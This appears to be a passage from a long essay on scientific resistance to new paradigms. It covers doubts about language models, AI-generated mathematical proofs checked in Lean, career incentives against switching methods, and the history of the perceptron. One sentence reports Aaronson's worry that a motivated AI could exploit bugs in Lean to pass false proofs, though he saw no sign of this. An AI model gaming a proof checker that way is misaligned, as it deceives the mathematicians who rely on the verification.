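In 2020, though, "Climbing towards NLU" did predict performance. The octopus in its thought experiment fails to give advice, which is an observable failure. An appendix also reported that GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, did badly when asked to complete the phrase "Three plus five equals", and argued that the problem was beyond any model trained purely on text. This was the kind of bold prediction Lakatos wanted, but it was already wrong. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, posted a few weeks before "Climbing towards NLU" was presented, reported that the model got two-digit additions right every time once it had seen some examples.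 OpenAI also checked whether GPT-3 had memorized its three-digit sums, and found fewer than 1% of them in the training text.

Bender and Koller limited their claim to systems that learn from text alone. That limit was in the original paper, not added later as an excuse. The claim applied to GPT-3, but later models are a less clean test of it because many of them also learn from images, people's ratings or the results of running computer code.

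The claim about meaning may still be right as a philosophical thesis, but someone who holds it that way can't use it to predict that the next model will be unable to do tasks such as answering a letter or planning a cyberattack.

### Contamination and brittleness

The more specific doubts have a better record, and a recent one shows how they should work. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The solutions were already in the literature, and Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about the Erdős problems, called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. When an OpenAI model did settle an 80-year-old Erdős question in 2026, that objection no longer applied, and Bloom was among the mathematicians who wrote remarks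 supporting the result.

Researchers can also look for signs of memorization within a test. A model that had simply stored the answers should do well even on questions people find hard. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared people with several models on 160 questions about the most plausible explanation of a situation. People scored 82.5% on the questions that DeepSeek-R1 got right, but only 47.8% on those it missed. The other models showed the same pattern. This is evidence against simple memorization, though perhaps weaker than it looks, because people did slightly worse than chance on the questions R1 missed, so the official answers to some of them may have been wrong.

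*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely checked physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the benchmark in the Sydney article, had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. Such errors make a good model look worse than it is, so flaws in tests do not always favor the model.

Brittleness is the tendency to fail when a question changes in ways that shouldn't matter. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 language models on a graduate economics exam. Adding irrelevant information to the problems lowered average accuracy from 55% to 44%, so a score on problems without such information overstates how well the models would do on problems that include it. The drop doesn't prove that the models lacked understanding, because irrelevant information misleads students too.

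The most thorough recent study of brittleness is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google. The researchers collected 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote the first versions in May and June 2026 and kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and reviewers agreed that a failure would look absurd. They then expanded each question into a family of four closely related ones and tested 18 models on them.

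The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required them to be right on every try and every variant in a family, their average fell to 86%. Some of that drop is expected from repetition alone, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The researchers were also looking for things that models get wrong when they chose the questions, so the 86% isn't an estimate of how reliable these models are on easy questions in general.

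Even so, the critics have a point, because a person who can count mugs can normally count them again, and the models' lapses were repeatable enough to measure. But 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning time helped much less with those than with text. This pattern looks more like a weakness in visual perception than an inability to understand language.

Whether consistency matters depends on how the model is used. A company that runs a model unsupervised needs it to be right nearly every time, but someone who can check the answers and try again needs only one correct answer. The top five models scored 100% by that second standard.

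### When a machine can check the answer

Results in mathematics are much harder to explain away. Nobody can have memorized the solution to a problem that is truly unsolved, and a computer can check the proof. The usual tool is Lean, a programming language in which a mathematician or an AI system writes out a theorem and its proof. Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results.

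A person still has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one in the paper. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, the blog of Imperial College London mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance, in which no whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. But the whole numbers used in the Lean version include zero, and three zeros satisfy the equation, so the statement is false.

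On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each in 2000. The equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's system proved that it could, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 AI agents running an unreleased model found the proof about 88 hours after the company launched the first agents. Writing and checking a Lean version of the proof took another 17 hours.

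Mathematicians mostly accepted the result quickly. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the problem, said he was "thrilled", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The American Mathematical Society called it "a milestone advance in human knowledge" in a post reproduced by Stuff, a South African news site. By mid-October, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, saw little doubt that the solution was correct. They found the written proof mostly incomprehensible but were confident because of the Lean version.

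Mathematicians were angry for other reasons. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on closely related problems, partly with OpenAI's models. OpenAI had started its effort after hearing rumors about their work, and Buckmaster appeared to suggest that it might have benefited from that work. OpenAI denied seeing the work but could not rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) celebrated the achievement but raised concerns about credit and about a model that outsiders could not use.

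The solution closely followed a strategy that Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had suggested, so a skeptic could argue that the AI had only finished what people had started. But the unfinished part was hard. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa knew how to add infinitely many well-behaved flows so that their sum broke down, but the force this required was not smooth. If the skeptic's explanation is right, AI should do much worse on problems where people haven't already done such groundwork.

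Evidence on that came within a month, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on October 6 with solutions or progress on 372 problems from many areas of mathematics. One proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems it is impractical to improve even slightly on the approximations that known methods give. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, had worked toward a proof for much of her career. *The Mathocalypse*, by her husband, Scott Aaronson (2026), includes the messages she sent him that night. She found the paper "horribly written" and unreadable without AI help, but reported that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", so it was not just the last step of an existing plan.

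About 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with Lean code, but for roughly 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. The day after the release, the company withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It corrected another 14 within 24 hours, according to Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI retire 3 manuscrits de maths produits par IA* (2026).

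None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. Six weeks later, Aaronson (2026) noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed retracting, while several without one had. Lean has had bugs that let people prove that 0 equals 1, and he thought a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such a bug, but he saw no sign that this was happening. This doubt is productive because anyone who holds it can look for the bug.

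Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI maths release* that the mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release called it "the beginning, not the completion". Avigad and colleagues complained that most of the write-ups were impenetrable and showed a disregard for readers. People can reasonably say that a proof nobody understands is of limited use to mathematics, but that claim is about the purpose of mathematics and doesn't help settle what AI can do.

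AI use became ordinary very fast. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) shows mathematicians how to check their own papers with the help of an AI subscription. Introducing it, Buzzard wrote that in 2024 he probably wouldn't have believed life in 2026 would be like this. By November 8, Aaronson (2026) was writing in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that open problems were "dropping like flies", including one that bears his name. On November 20, Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #196* that within a week Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines. On November 23, three computer scientists published a long-sought algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, and said AI had generated the main ideas.

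Moshkovitz and her colleagues had as much invested in human mathematics as NLP researchers had in their methods, and they accepted the results anyway. This suggests that having a career at stake is not enough to make experts deny a result when anyone can check it. The comparison is imperfect because by 2026 mathematicians had watched language models improve steadily for years, whereas in 2020 NLP researchers were looking at the first model of its kind. The mathematicians might have been slower to accept the Navier–Stokes proof if it had arrived without warning.

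Checking a proof doesn't persuade everyone. Anthropic and then OpenAI proved another famous conjecture in theoretical computer science on the same November day. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) predicted that many people would use trivial details, such as unused lines of Lean code, to declare the proofs false, and he had lost patience with them.

The same post contains a good example of a small, honest change of belief. Aaronson had been 97% sure that P is not equal to NP, the most famous open conjecture in his field, which says roughly that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. He went down to 95% after AI refuted a stronger assumption of the same kind, then back up to 96% after the November proofs. Changing your mind this little after an unwelcome result isn't necessarily stubborn. The drop to 95% implies that he thought the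 refutation was about 1.7 times as likely if P equals NP as if it doesn't, and he could stay confident without making excuses for the result.

### Collins on frontier science

Mathematics may be a special case. In September 2026, days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, the sociologist Harry Collins argued in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* that we can infer little about science from success in mathematics. He wrote that computers do very well in closed domains, where the rules are fixed or people have already cleaned up the data, and can even make discoveries there that people never could. His examples include chess, much of mathematics and protein structure prediction.

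Collins's historical example is BACON, a program from the 1980s that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. BACON found the pattern in data that already fitted the laws. Kepler had to work out which observations to trust and what would count as a result, and Collins thinks this is what scientists do at the frontier of research.

Collins also argues that intelligence lies in human groups more than in individual brains, just as the English language belongs to its speakers collectively and no single speaker controls how it changes. People become scientists by immersion in a community of scientists, and such a community develops new language when it meets something unforeseen. In his view, LLMs imitate members of a group from the text the group has produced, so well that one must look very carefully to see the difference. But they can't help the group invent new language,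 because they don't take part in its life.

Collins's argument is better than the octopus argument because it identifies where machines should fail, and he named the exempt domains in advance. The Unique Games proof, which uses a bizarre new code, is evidence that AI can invent concepts, but Collins can fairly reply that he had already classed mathematics as closed. If AI succeeds in some branch of experimental science and he then decides that the branch was closed all along, his distinction will have become an after-the-fact adjustment that predicts nothing.

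The strongest reply to Collins accepts his premise that intelligence belongs to groups, and points out that nothing in his theory requires every member of a group to be human. The agents that worked on Navier–Stokes sent one another 2.7 million messages, and OpenAI passed the most useful insights from one group of agents to the others. In the case of the network algorithm, three computer scientists took an AI's ideas, verified and simplified them, and put them into a form their colleagues could use. New ideas normally enter a community in much the same way. Collins would have to explain why a system that contributes to a community's conversation every day is not a member of that community.

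Collins might answer that these agents still never have to decide whether a strange instrument reading is a discovery or a fault, and the mathematical results don't test that. His own wording is also less absolute than the magazine's. According to the magazine's introduction to his essay, AI will "never" make a genuine scientific discovery, but Collins answers "Not yet" when he asks whether machines can mimic human intelligence well enough to pass as one of us.

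## Careers, skills and reputation as reasons not to switch

Dana Moshkovitz accepted the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture almost at once, although she had spent much of her career looking for one. But accepting a result doesn't require a researcher to take up a new kind of work. When one method displaces another, researchers also have to decide whether to give up what they are good at, and doing so can set them back years.

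Credential investment is anything a researcher has built up that would lose its value if a particular method did. For example, a professor who has spent twenty years on parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences, may know many tricks for improving them, supervise students who are halfway through dissertations on them, and hold a grant to develop better ones. Colleagues ask for the professor's opinion because of this work. If a language model makes parsers unnecessary, the professor's skills, students' projects, grant and reputation lose value together.

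The historian I. Bernard Cohen wrote that every successful scientist has "a vested intellectual, social, and even financial interest in maintaining the status quo" (quoted in Rappa and Debackere, 1992, *Youth and scientific innovation*). Age is only a rough guide to the size of that interest. A student of twenty-eight with a nearly finished dissertation may have more to lose than a scientist of sixty who has just changed fields.

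### Belief and choice

Researchers who have invested in an old method may stay with it for two reasons. Their investment can bias their beliefs, so that they demand more evidence for the new method than they would if they had nothing at stake. Or they can judge the evidence fairly and still decide that switching isn't worth it for them. The two are easy to confuse because researchers go on publishing the same sort of paper in both cases.

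A simple model shows how the second can happen. The numbers are invented. A researcher who stays with the old method earns 1 unit a year if it survives and 0.3 if it loses. One who switches spends three years retraining and earns nothing during that time. After that, the researcher earns 2 a year if the new method wins and 0.3 if it doesn't. If *p* is the researcher's confidence that the new method will win and *T* is the number of working years left, the expected totals are:

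staying = *T* × (1 − 0.7*p*)

switching = (*T* − 3) × (0.3 + 1.7*p*)

Setting the two equal gives the confidence above which switching pays.

| Working years left | Switching pays above |
|---|---|
| 30 | 33% |
| 20 | 35% |
| 10 | 42% |
| 6 | 55% |
| 4 | 82% |
| 3 | Never |

Suppose two colleagues both think the new method has a 45% chance of winning. The one with 30 years left before retirement expects a payoff of about 28.8 units from switching and 20.6 from staying, so she switches. The one with 6 years left expects 3.2 from switching and 4.1 from staying, so he stays. An observer who only counted papers would think the older colleague was in denial, even though the two agree about the evidence.

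The threshold rises by only two percentage points as the years left in a career fall from 30 to 20, and climbs steeply only near the end. If retraining were the only obstacle, researchers aged 35 and 45 should behave much alike, and only those close to retirement should refuse to switch in large numbers.

Differences in job security can reverse the effect of age. Suppose a young researcher without a permanent post would lose their job if they switched to a method that failed, and so earn nothing instead of 0.3. With 30 years left, that researcher needs 40% confidence to switch, more than the 35% that a tenured colleague with 20 years left needs.

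One way to tell whether older researchers keep using an old method out of bias or by reasonable choice is to ask what they advise their students to do. In the example, an unbiased colleague with 6 years left would stay with the old method but tell a student with 30 years ahead to learn the new one. A colleague whose investment had distorted their beliefs would tell the student to stay with the old method too.

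### When a leading scientist dies

Planck thought that new truths win once their opponents are dead. This is hard to test by watching scientists grow old, because their fields change for many other reasons in the meantime. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) looked at early deaths instead. Of the 12,935 elite life scientists on their list, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. The median age at death was 61, and about 41% of the deaths were sudden.

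The economists wanted to define each scientist's field without relying on who cited or worked with whom, because those were among the things they planned to measure. They started with the papers each scientist had published in the five years before death as last author, the position that life scientists give to the head of the laboratory. An algorithm in PubMed, a large index of medical research, then used titles, abstracts and keywords to find papers on similar topics. Each of the scientist's papers, together with the papers related to it, made up one small subfield. For example, the laboratory of Ira Herskowitz, a biologist who died in 2003, had published a paper in *Science* in 1998 on how yeast forms spores, and the algorithm found 72 papers related to it.

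To find a comparison for each subfield, Azoulay and his co-authors looked for papers from the same journal and year, with similar numbers of authors and citations, whose last author was a living star of about the same age. One match for the yeast paper was a study of hepatitis C by the biophysicist Alan Perelson's team. They compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 that had not. The two groups had followed similar trends before the deaths, so a gap that opened afterward was probably due to the loss.

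| Papers in the subfield, leaving out the star's own | Change after the death, relative to matched subfields |
|---|---|
| All papers | Up 5.2% (imprecise) |
| Papers by the star's past collaborators | Down 20.7% |
| Papers by everyone else | Up 8.6% |
| Papers by everyone else that rank in the top 1% for citations | Up about 38% |

Research grants followed much the same pattern as papers. The effects grew over time, and by five years after the death, the extra papers by non-collaborators fully offset the decline in collaborators' papers.

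Most of the growth came not from the star's existing rivals but from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, though they were not necessarily beginners. Kuhn had written that the inventors of new paradigms are almost always either very young or very new to the field, and here newness to the field was what counted. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on more recent ideas and mostly did not build on the star's work.

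Azoulay and colleagues concluded that outsiders had stayed away because they were put off by the prospect of challenging a luminary. The stars were rarely in a position to block them. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars sat on the panels that review grant applications for the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, and only three edited journals. After the deaths, outsiders' papers rose by about 13% in the subfields of the more highly cited stars, but by only about 4% in those of the less cited ones.

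They also found some signs that outsiders entered less when the subfield was tightly knit or relied heavily on its own earlier papers, and when the star's surviving collaborators sat on grant panels, wrote many editorials or held much of the funding. This evidence is weaker because the differences were often too small to rule out chance and the subfields may have differed in other ways.

All this is good evidence that an eminent person can deter others from entering a field, but not that the person persuades them, because the study didn't measure what anyone believed. The newcomers may have thought for years that their ideas were better but judged that pursuing them in that field wasn't worthwhile, much like the colleague with 6 years left in the switching model. The newcomers' work also did not radically disrupt the subfields, as measured by how far new papers displace older ones, so there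 was often no new truth for the star to oppose.

The effect also came mainly from stars who died relatively young, and was small and uncertain when older stars died. If the main obstacle were old people who refuse to change their minds, the deaths of the oldest should have made the most difference, although some of them may already have lost their influence.

It is also unclear whether science as a whole gained. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so their papers in the star's subfield replaced work they would have done elsewhere. The 2015 working paper by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin ended by suggesting that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long". But the published version calls the effect on social welfare ambiguous, since a strong leader may help a young field settle on shared methods and build on them.

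### Are older scientists slower to accept new theories?

Other researchers have tested Planck's principle more directly, by recording when individual scientists accepted a theory and comparing their ages. In 1978 David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond did this for Darwin's theory of evolution. They tracked the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859, when Darwin published the theory, to 1869. Among the large majority who had accepted it by 1869, age made no difference to how quickly they did so. The minority who still rejected it after that were almost ten years older on average than those who had accepted it. Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, therefore slightly overstates the result when it reports that age had no influence on acceptance.

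Age therefore helped predict which naturalists would not accept evolution within the decade, but not which would accept it first. The switching model suggests a similar pattern, with age mattering mostly at the end of a career. The parallel is loose, though, because a naturalist could accept evolution without three years of retraining.

Surprisingly, Peter Messeri found that the first scientists to adopt plate tectonics, the theory that the earth's crust consists of large moving plates, tended to be further into their careers than their colleagues. He used the publications of 96 North American earth scientists to date when each one began to work on the assumption that the crust moves. Those who had done so by 1963, when most of their colleagues still thought the idea absurd, were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who had not. For those who switched in 1964, the gap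 was 23 years. Strong new evidence arrived in 1966 and 1967, and the gap narrowed and then reversed as younger scientists adopted the idea.

Messeri attributed this to career risk. Supporting a disreputable theory can damage a career, and established scientists can best withstand the damage. Once the theory is respectable, the risk disappears and younger scientists adopt it faster because they have less to unlearn. Only a few people switched early, so the exact size of the gaps is uncertain. But the eighteenth-century chemical revolution followed a similar sequence. The first converts to Lavoisier's oxygen theory were middle-aged men with close ties to him, and younger chemists became more likely than older ones to adopt it only after 1785, when the theory was already winning.

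Planck's own experience is a poor example of his principle. The dispute over the second law of thermodynamics that prompted his remark seems to have lasted little more than ten years. Wilhelm Ostwald, one of his leading opponents, was only five years older than Planck. Ludwig Boltzmann, whose work did much to win the argument for Planck's side, was fourteen years older.

Language models are neural networks. Some highly respected AI researchers had declared early ones fundamentally flawed, and in the early 1970s perhaps a few hundred people worldwide still worked on neural networks. By the end of the 1980s, several thousand did. *The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology* (Rappa and Debackere, 1991) reports a survey of people who had recently published on neural networks, which drew 720 responses. The paper classes the quarter who had entered the field earliest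 as "pioneers". Among the 377 academics analyzed, nearly 70% of the pioneers had entered the field as students, compared with about 54% of those who came later.

Pioneers who had started as students gave much the same reasons for entering as pioneers who already had their degrees. Both groups cared more than latecomers about the subject's intellectual appeal and less about funding, recognition or what leading researchers thought. Across the whole sample, students and graduates differed clearly on only two reasons, the availability of funding and the cost of getting started, and both mattered less to students. If students find it easier to enter an unpopular field, it may be because they have fewer bills to pay and less to lose, rather than because they are more open-minded, as Planck's remark about a new generation might suggest.

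Rappa and Debackere pointed out that older pioneers were more likely to have retired by the time of the survey, which would exaggerate the share of students. The survey also missed everyone who had tried neural networks and given up. The pioneers were unusually determined to stay in the field and typically planned to continue for more than ten years, but that may partly be because the less determined ones had already left.

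*资深科学家的颠覆性成果“更长久”* (Wang Fang 王方, 2026) reports on a much larger study, published in October 2026, of more than 11 million papers by about 206,000 researchers, all with careers of over 40 years. The team counted a paper as disruptive if later papers tended to cite it without also citing the work it had built on. Researchers became less likely to write highly disruptive papers as their careers went on, but the chance of writing one that later work did not displace rose from about 1% at the start of a career to about 2.2% after 40 years.

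This is weak evidence against the idea that scientists simply lose their originality. Balazs Aczel, a psychologist at Eötvös Loránd University in Hungary, told Wang that a young scientist with a disruptive idea may invite a senior one to be a co-author, so readers can't tell from the names on a paper whose idea it was. Fame could also keep an older scientist's papers in circulation.

Overall, age explains little about who accepts a new theory, and its effect can change direction as the theory gains support. The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?* (Sobchuk and Beheim, 2025) separates the effects of new authors arriving, old ones leaving, and individuals changing what they write about, using 23,162 works of fiction published between 1850 and 1940. Turnover among authors did more than individual change to shift what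 books were about, and arrivals had almost twice the effect of departures.

### Dissertations and tenure after GPT-3

The change in NLP was too fast for deaths or retirements to explain much of it. The surge of papers about language models took about three years, less time than many people spend on a doctorate. New researchers probably account for part of the rise, but many people already in the field must have changed what they worked on.

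Christopher Callison-Burch had what he called a "career-existential crisis" when he got early access to GPT-3 in 2020, well before most of his colleagues saw what such models could mean for their careers. He tried the model on problems that his recent doctoral students had solved in their dissertations, and told Quanta Magazine that he thought he could reproduce in a month what had taken a student five years. GPT-3 also seemed to handle many of the standard tasks he had worked on during his career on the first attempt.

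Callison-Burch, a professor, had a great deal invested in the older methods. This made it painful to see their value collapse, but he accepted that it was happening. He was better protected than his students. "It helps to have tenure when something like this happens," he said of ChatGPT's arrival, and he recalled that some doctoral students formed support groups.

Liam Dugan, a second-year doctoral student soon after ChatGPT came out, said that students further along had to "pivot hard". He thought many research directions had nothing intellectual left to do except apply the language model. Nobody he knew quit, but some became cynical or were slow to adapt. One of Ray Mooney's students at the University of Texas considered dropping out because the most important work might be in industry, and Mooney thought the student might be right. Julie Kallini, who started her doctorate in 2023, had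 no old project to abandon. She was unsure where her work would lead, as was everyone else, and she concentrated on the fundamentals of machine learning.

Like a professor near retirement, a student near the end of a dissertation can have too little time left to retrain. A student with one year of funding left cannot spend three years learning a new method, however convincing it is. But the professor can finish a career on the old method, while the student has to look for a job with it. Such students may have had the most urgent reason to switch and been among those with the least time to do so.

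Some researchers had to switch to keep their jobs. Nazneen Rajani and her colleagues at Hugging Face had mostly worked on whatever they wanted. After ChatGPT came out, her manager called and made moving to large models a condition of staying. She said it "definitely felt not so good", but she later helped build an open-source reproduction of ChatGPT, which helped her raise money for her own company. She had thought since 2017 that transformers were a turning point, so she switched because her employer required it, not because she had only just recognized their importance.

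Most people needed far less than three years to learn to use models that took instructions in plain language. If the retraining period in the switching model is set to zero, switching is worthwhile for everyone at any confidence above 29%, however long they have left in their careers. This may be why the field's work changed so quickly once ChatGPT had removed most of the doubt. Dugan recalled that by December 2023, one leading conference was full of work on prompting and evaluating language models. Few universities, however, had the money to build a large model.

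### Did investment delay belief, or only work?

There is fairly good evidence that researchers' investment in their careers and skills delayed their move to new work. Callison-Burch and Christopher Potts both recognized in 2020 that GPT-3 was something new, but papers about language models did not surge until 2023. Some researchers, though, had other reasons to hold back. Anna Rogers considered building another benchmark after GPT-3 appeared, but decided that testing a private company's system was "product testing for free" and not a research question. She could have held that view however capable she thought the model was.

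It is harder to show that investment delayed belief. The 2022 survey of the field found no clear split between senior researchers and newcomers. Dugan dismissed the believers in scaling that year despite having almost nothing invested, while Callison-Burch, who had much more to lose, had been shaken two years earlier after trying GPT-3 himself. That experience seems to have mattered more than his age or his stake in the older methods.

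Peer review provides another rough check, because reviewers judge work that may compete with their own. *Is novel research worth doing?*, a study of peer review at 49 journals, found that reviewers did not give substantially lower ratings to papers that were more novel. This is evidence against a general tendency to reject new ideas out of self-interest. It is weaker evidence about a case like GPT-3, because most novel papers don't threaten to make a reviewer's whole specialty obsolete.

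Seniority is a poor measure of investment, since students with half-finished dissertations are also heavily invested. A better test would compare the beliefs recorded before ChatGPT by researchers of the same age and knowledge whose work differed in how exposed it was to replacement by language models. Investment could also have delayed belief by giving researchers less reason to look for evidence. A professor three years from retirement who would not switch even if certain that the new method would win has little professional reason to spend a week finding out whether it works. That professor may end up badly informed without having been biased about any evidence they saw.

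Researchers can also become invested in the new approach. In late 2023 Yejin Choi presented results showing that the latest GPT models, which had seemed good at multiplication, were very bad at multiplying three- or four-digit numbers. People who did no experiments themselves asked whether she had done hers correctly, which had never happened to her before. "It was almost as if I'd hurt their baby," she told Quanta Magazine. She thought it important to study the models' limits but did not want to be known only as a naysayer, and by the time of the interview she was thinking about other problems. Three years earlier, NLP researchers had frowned on papers that were mainly about GPT-3, but now a researcher could lose goodwill by criticizing the models.

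## Control over publication, funding and equipment

Losing colleagues' goodwill hurts a researcher because those colleagues also review the researcher's papers and grant applications. But reviewers can hold back a rival approach without being hostile or even stubborn. Reviewers in a field share standards about what counts as a good result. Funders rely on those reviewers, and students go where the funding is. An approach with little money and few students produces few results, so the reviewers see no reason to change their standards.

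Funding can shift slowly even when a new approach is more productive than the old one. Suppose a funder divides its budget between the two every three years, in proportion to the good results each produced in the last round, and the new approach starts with 5%. If both are equally productive per dollar, its share stays at 5%. If the new approach is twice as productive, its share rises to 10%, 17%, 30% and 46% over the next four rounds, and passes half only in the fifth, after 15 years.

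The new approach may also be better only in large projects, which a 5% share of the funding can't pay for. Its share then never grows, even though the funder rewards results fairly every time. Measures of recognition delay don't count this loss, because they start from the date of adequate public evidence and nobody could afford to produce that evidence.

### Rosenblatt's perceptron

The best-documented case in AI is the perceptron, an early neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in the late 1950s. For *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved, including two officials who had handled the US Navy's grants.

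A simple perceptron multiplies each signal from a grid of light sensors by a weight, adds up the results and fires if the total passes a threshold. When it gives a wrong answer, a training procedure adjusts the weights. Rosenblatt believed that if any set of weights could do a task, the procedure would find one in a finite number of steps. Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at MIT, didn't believe this at first, but it turned out to be mathematically correct.

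Rosenblatt and the Navy presented a computer simulation to the press in July 1958. It correctly identified whether a square was on the left or the right in 97 of 100 trials. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a machine able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". As Olazaran points out, the perceptron compared images by how much they overlapped, so it could not have told squares from triangles of about the same size in random positions. Rosenblatt later complained about the newspapers, but Marshall Yovits, who was responsible for the Navy's grant, said his office had welcomed the publicity because it needed public support.

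Minsky had tried neural networks and abandoned them for symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. In about 1963 he and Seymour Papert, a mathematician who had just come to MIT, set out to show what perceptrons could and could not do. Funding was one of their motives. Minsky told Olazaran that by 1965 neural network researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines" but didn't seem to be making progress.

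### What Minsky and Papert proved

Their book, *Perceptrons*, came out in 1969. The simplest task that defeats a perceptron with one layer of adjustable weights is "exclusive or", which means telling whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are different. The perceptron fires when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ is greater than a threshold *t*. To do the task, it must meet four conditions:

- It stays silent for 0 and 0, so *t* cannot be negative.
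- It fires for 1 and 0, so *w*₁ > *t*.
- It fires for 0 and 1, so *w*₂ > *t*.
- It stays silent for 1 and 1, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t*.

Adding the second and third conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least as large as *t*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ > *t*, which contradicts the fourth condition. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so training cannot find them.

Minsky and Papert proved much deeper results of this kind about images, including that it is hard for a perceptron to tell whether the number of lit points is odd. Papert (1988) pointed out in *One AI or Many?* that a small one-layer perceptron can easily distinguish triangles from squares, but only a very large one can tell whether a figure is in one piece.

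A network with a second layer can compute exclusive or. One unit in the middle layer fires if at least one input is on, another fires if both are, and the output unit fires if the first does and the second doesn't. Researchers had been working on such networks long before 1969 but lacked a good way to train them, because when a network with several layers makes a mistake, it is hard to tell which weights caused it.

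Minsky and Papert had no proof that this was impossible. They wrote of "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and called confirming or rejecting that judgment an important research problem. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, objected in a 1970 review that the machine they had analyzed was "not at all what a Perceptron enthusiast would consider a typical Perceptron". He thought, correctly, that the abilities of more complex perceptrons were still mostly unexplored.

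### The money ran out before the book

Olazaran's interviews suggest that most of the money for neural network research had gone by the time *Perceptrons* appeared, although a popular story holds that the book killed the research. A group at the Stanford Research Institute lost its neural network funding in 1966 and went on to build Shakey, a robot controlled by symbolic AI. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had moved on to antennas and telephone systems. Widrow considered the book's proofs "pretty much irrelevant", because his networks had been more sophisticated than the ones in the book.

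Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research, said he knew "for a fact" that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book appeared. The office could offer $40,000 or $50,000. ARPA (now DARPA) could give hundreds of thousands or even millions, but it wanted applications, and Rosenblatt's work was closer to traditional science. Yovits added that Rosenblatt had never received a security clearance, because of his involvement in a peace movement during the Korean War.

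US science funding grew more slowly from about 1965, and a clause in the Pentagon's 1970 budget restricted its research money to projects directly relevant to the military. A Cornell colleague said Rosenblatt's grants had "melted like summer snow". Rosenblatt was still working on a perceptron that would see, hear and speak when he died in a boating accident in 1971.

Symbolic AI researchers also had better access to computers. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, began collaborating at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit that supported the Air Force. According to Communications of the ACM, their jobs there gave them access to one of the first modern computers in the United States and to a programmer who could fit their work into its tiny memory. In the following years, Olazaran found, symbolic researchers at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford monopolized access to computing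 resources.

In 1976 Newell and Simon cited "the absence of specific competing hypotheses" as part of the evidence for their theory of intelligence. There were few competing hypotheses partly because hardly anyone had the money to develop them.

### The official history and Papert's version

In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran examined the accepted view among AI researchers that Minsky and Papert had shown that neural networks could not progress and the field had to abandon them. He argued that this official history grew out of the rise of symbolic AI and helped to legitimize it, and that people rewrote the history after neural networks revived.

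Minsky had encouraged the official version. In a 1981 magazine profile, he said there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and that "our book put a stop to those". He said this was because he and Papert had worked on the book a year too long and had settled all the easy conjectures, which left nothing for students to do.

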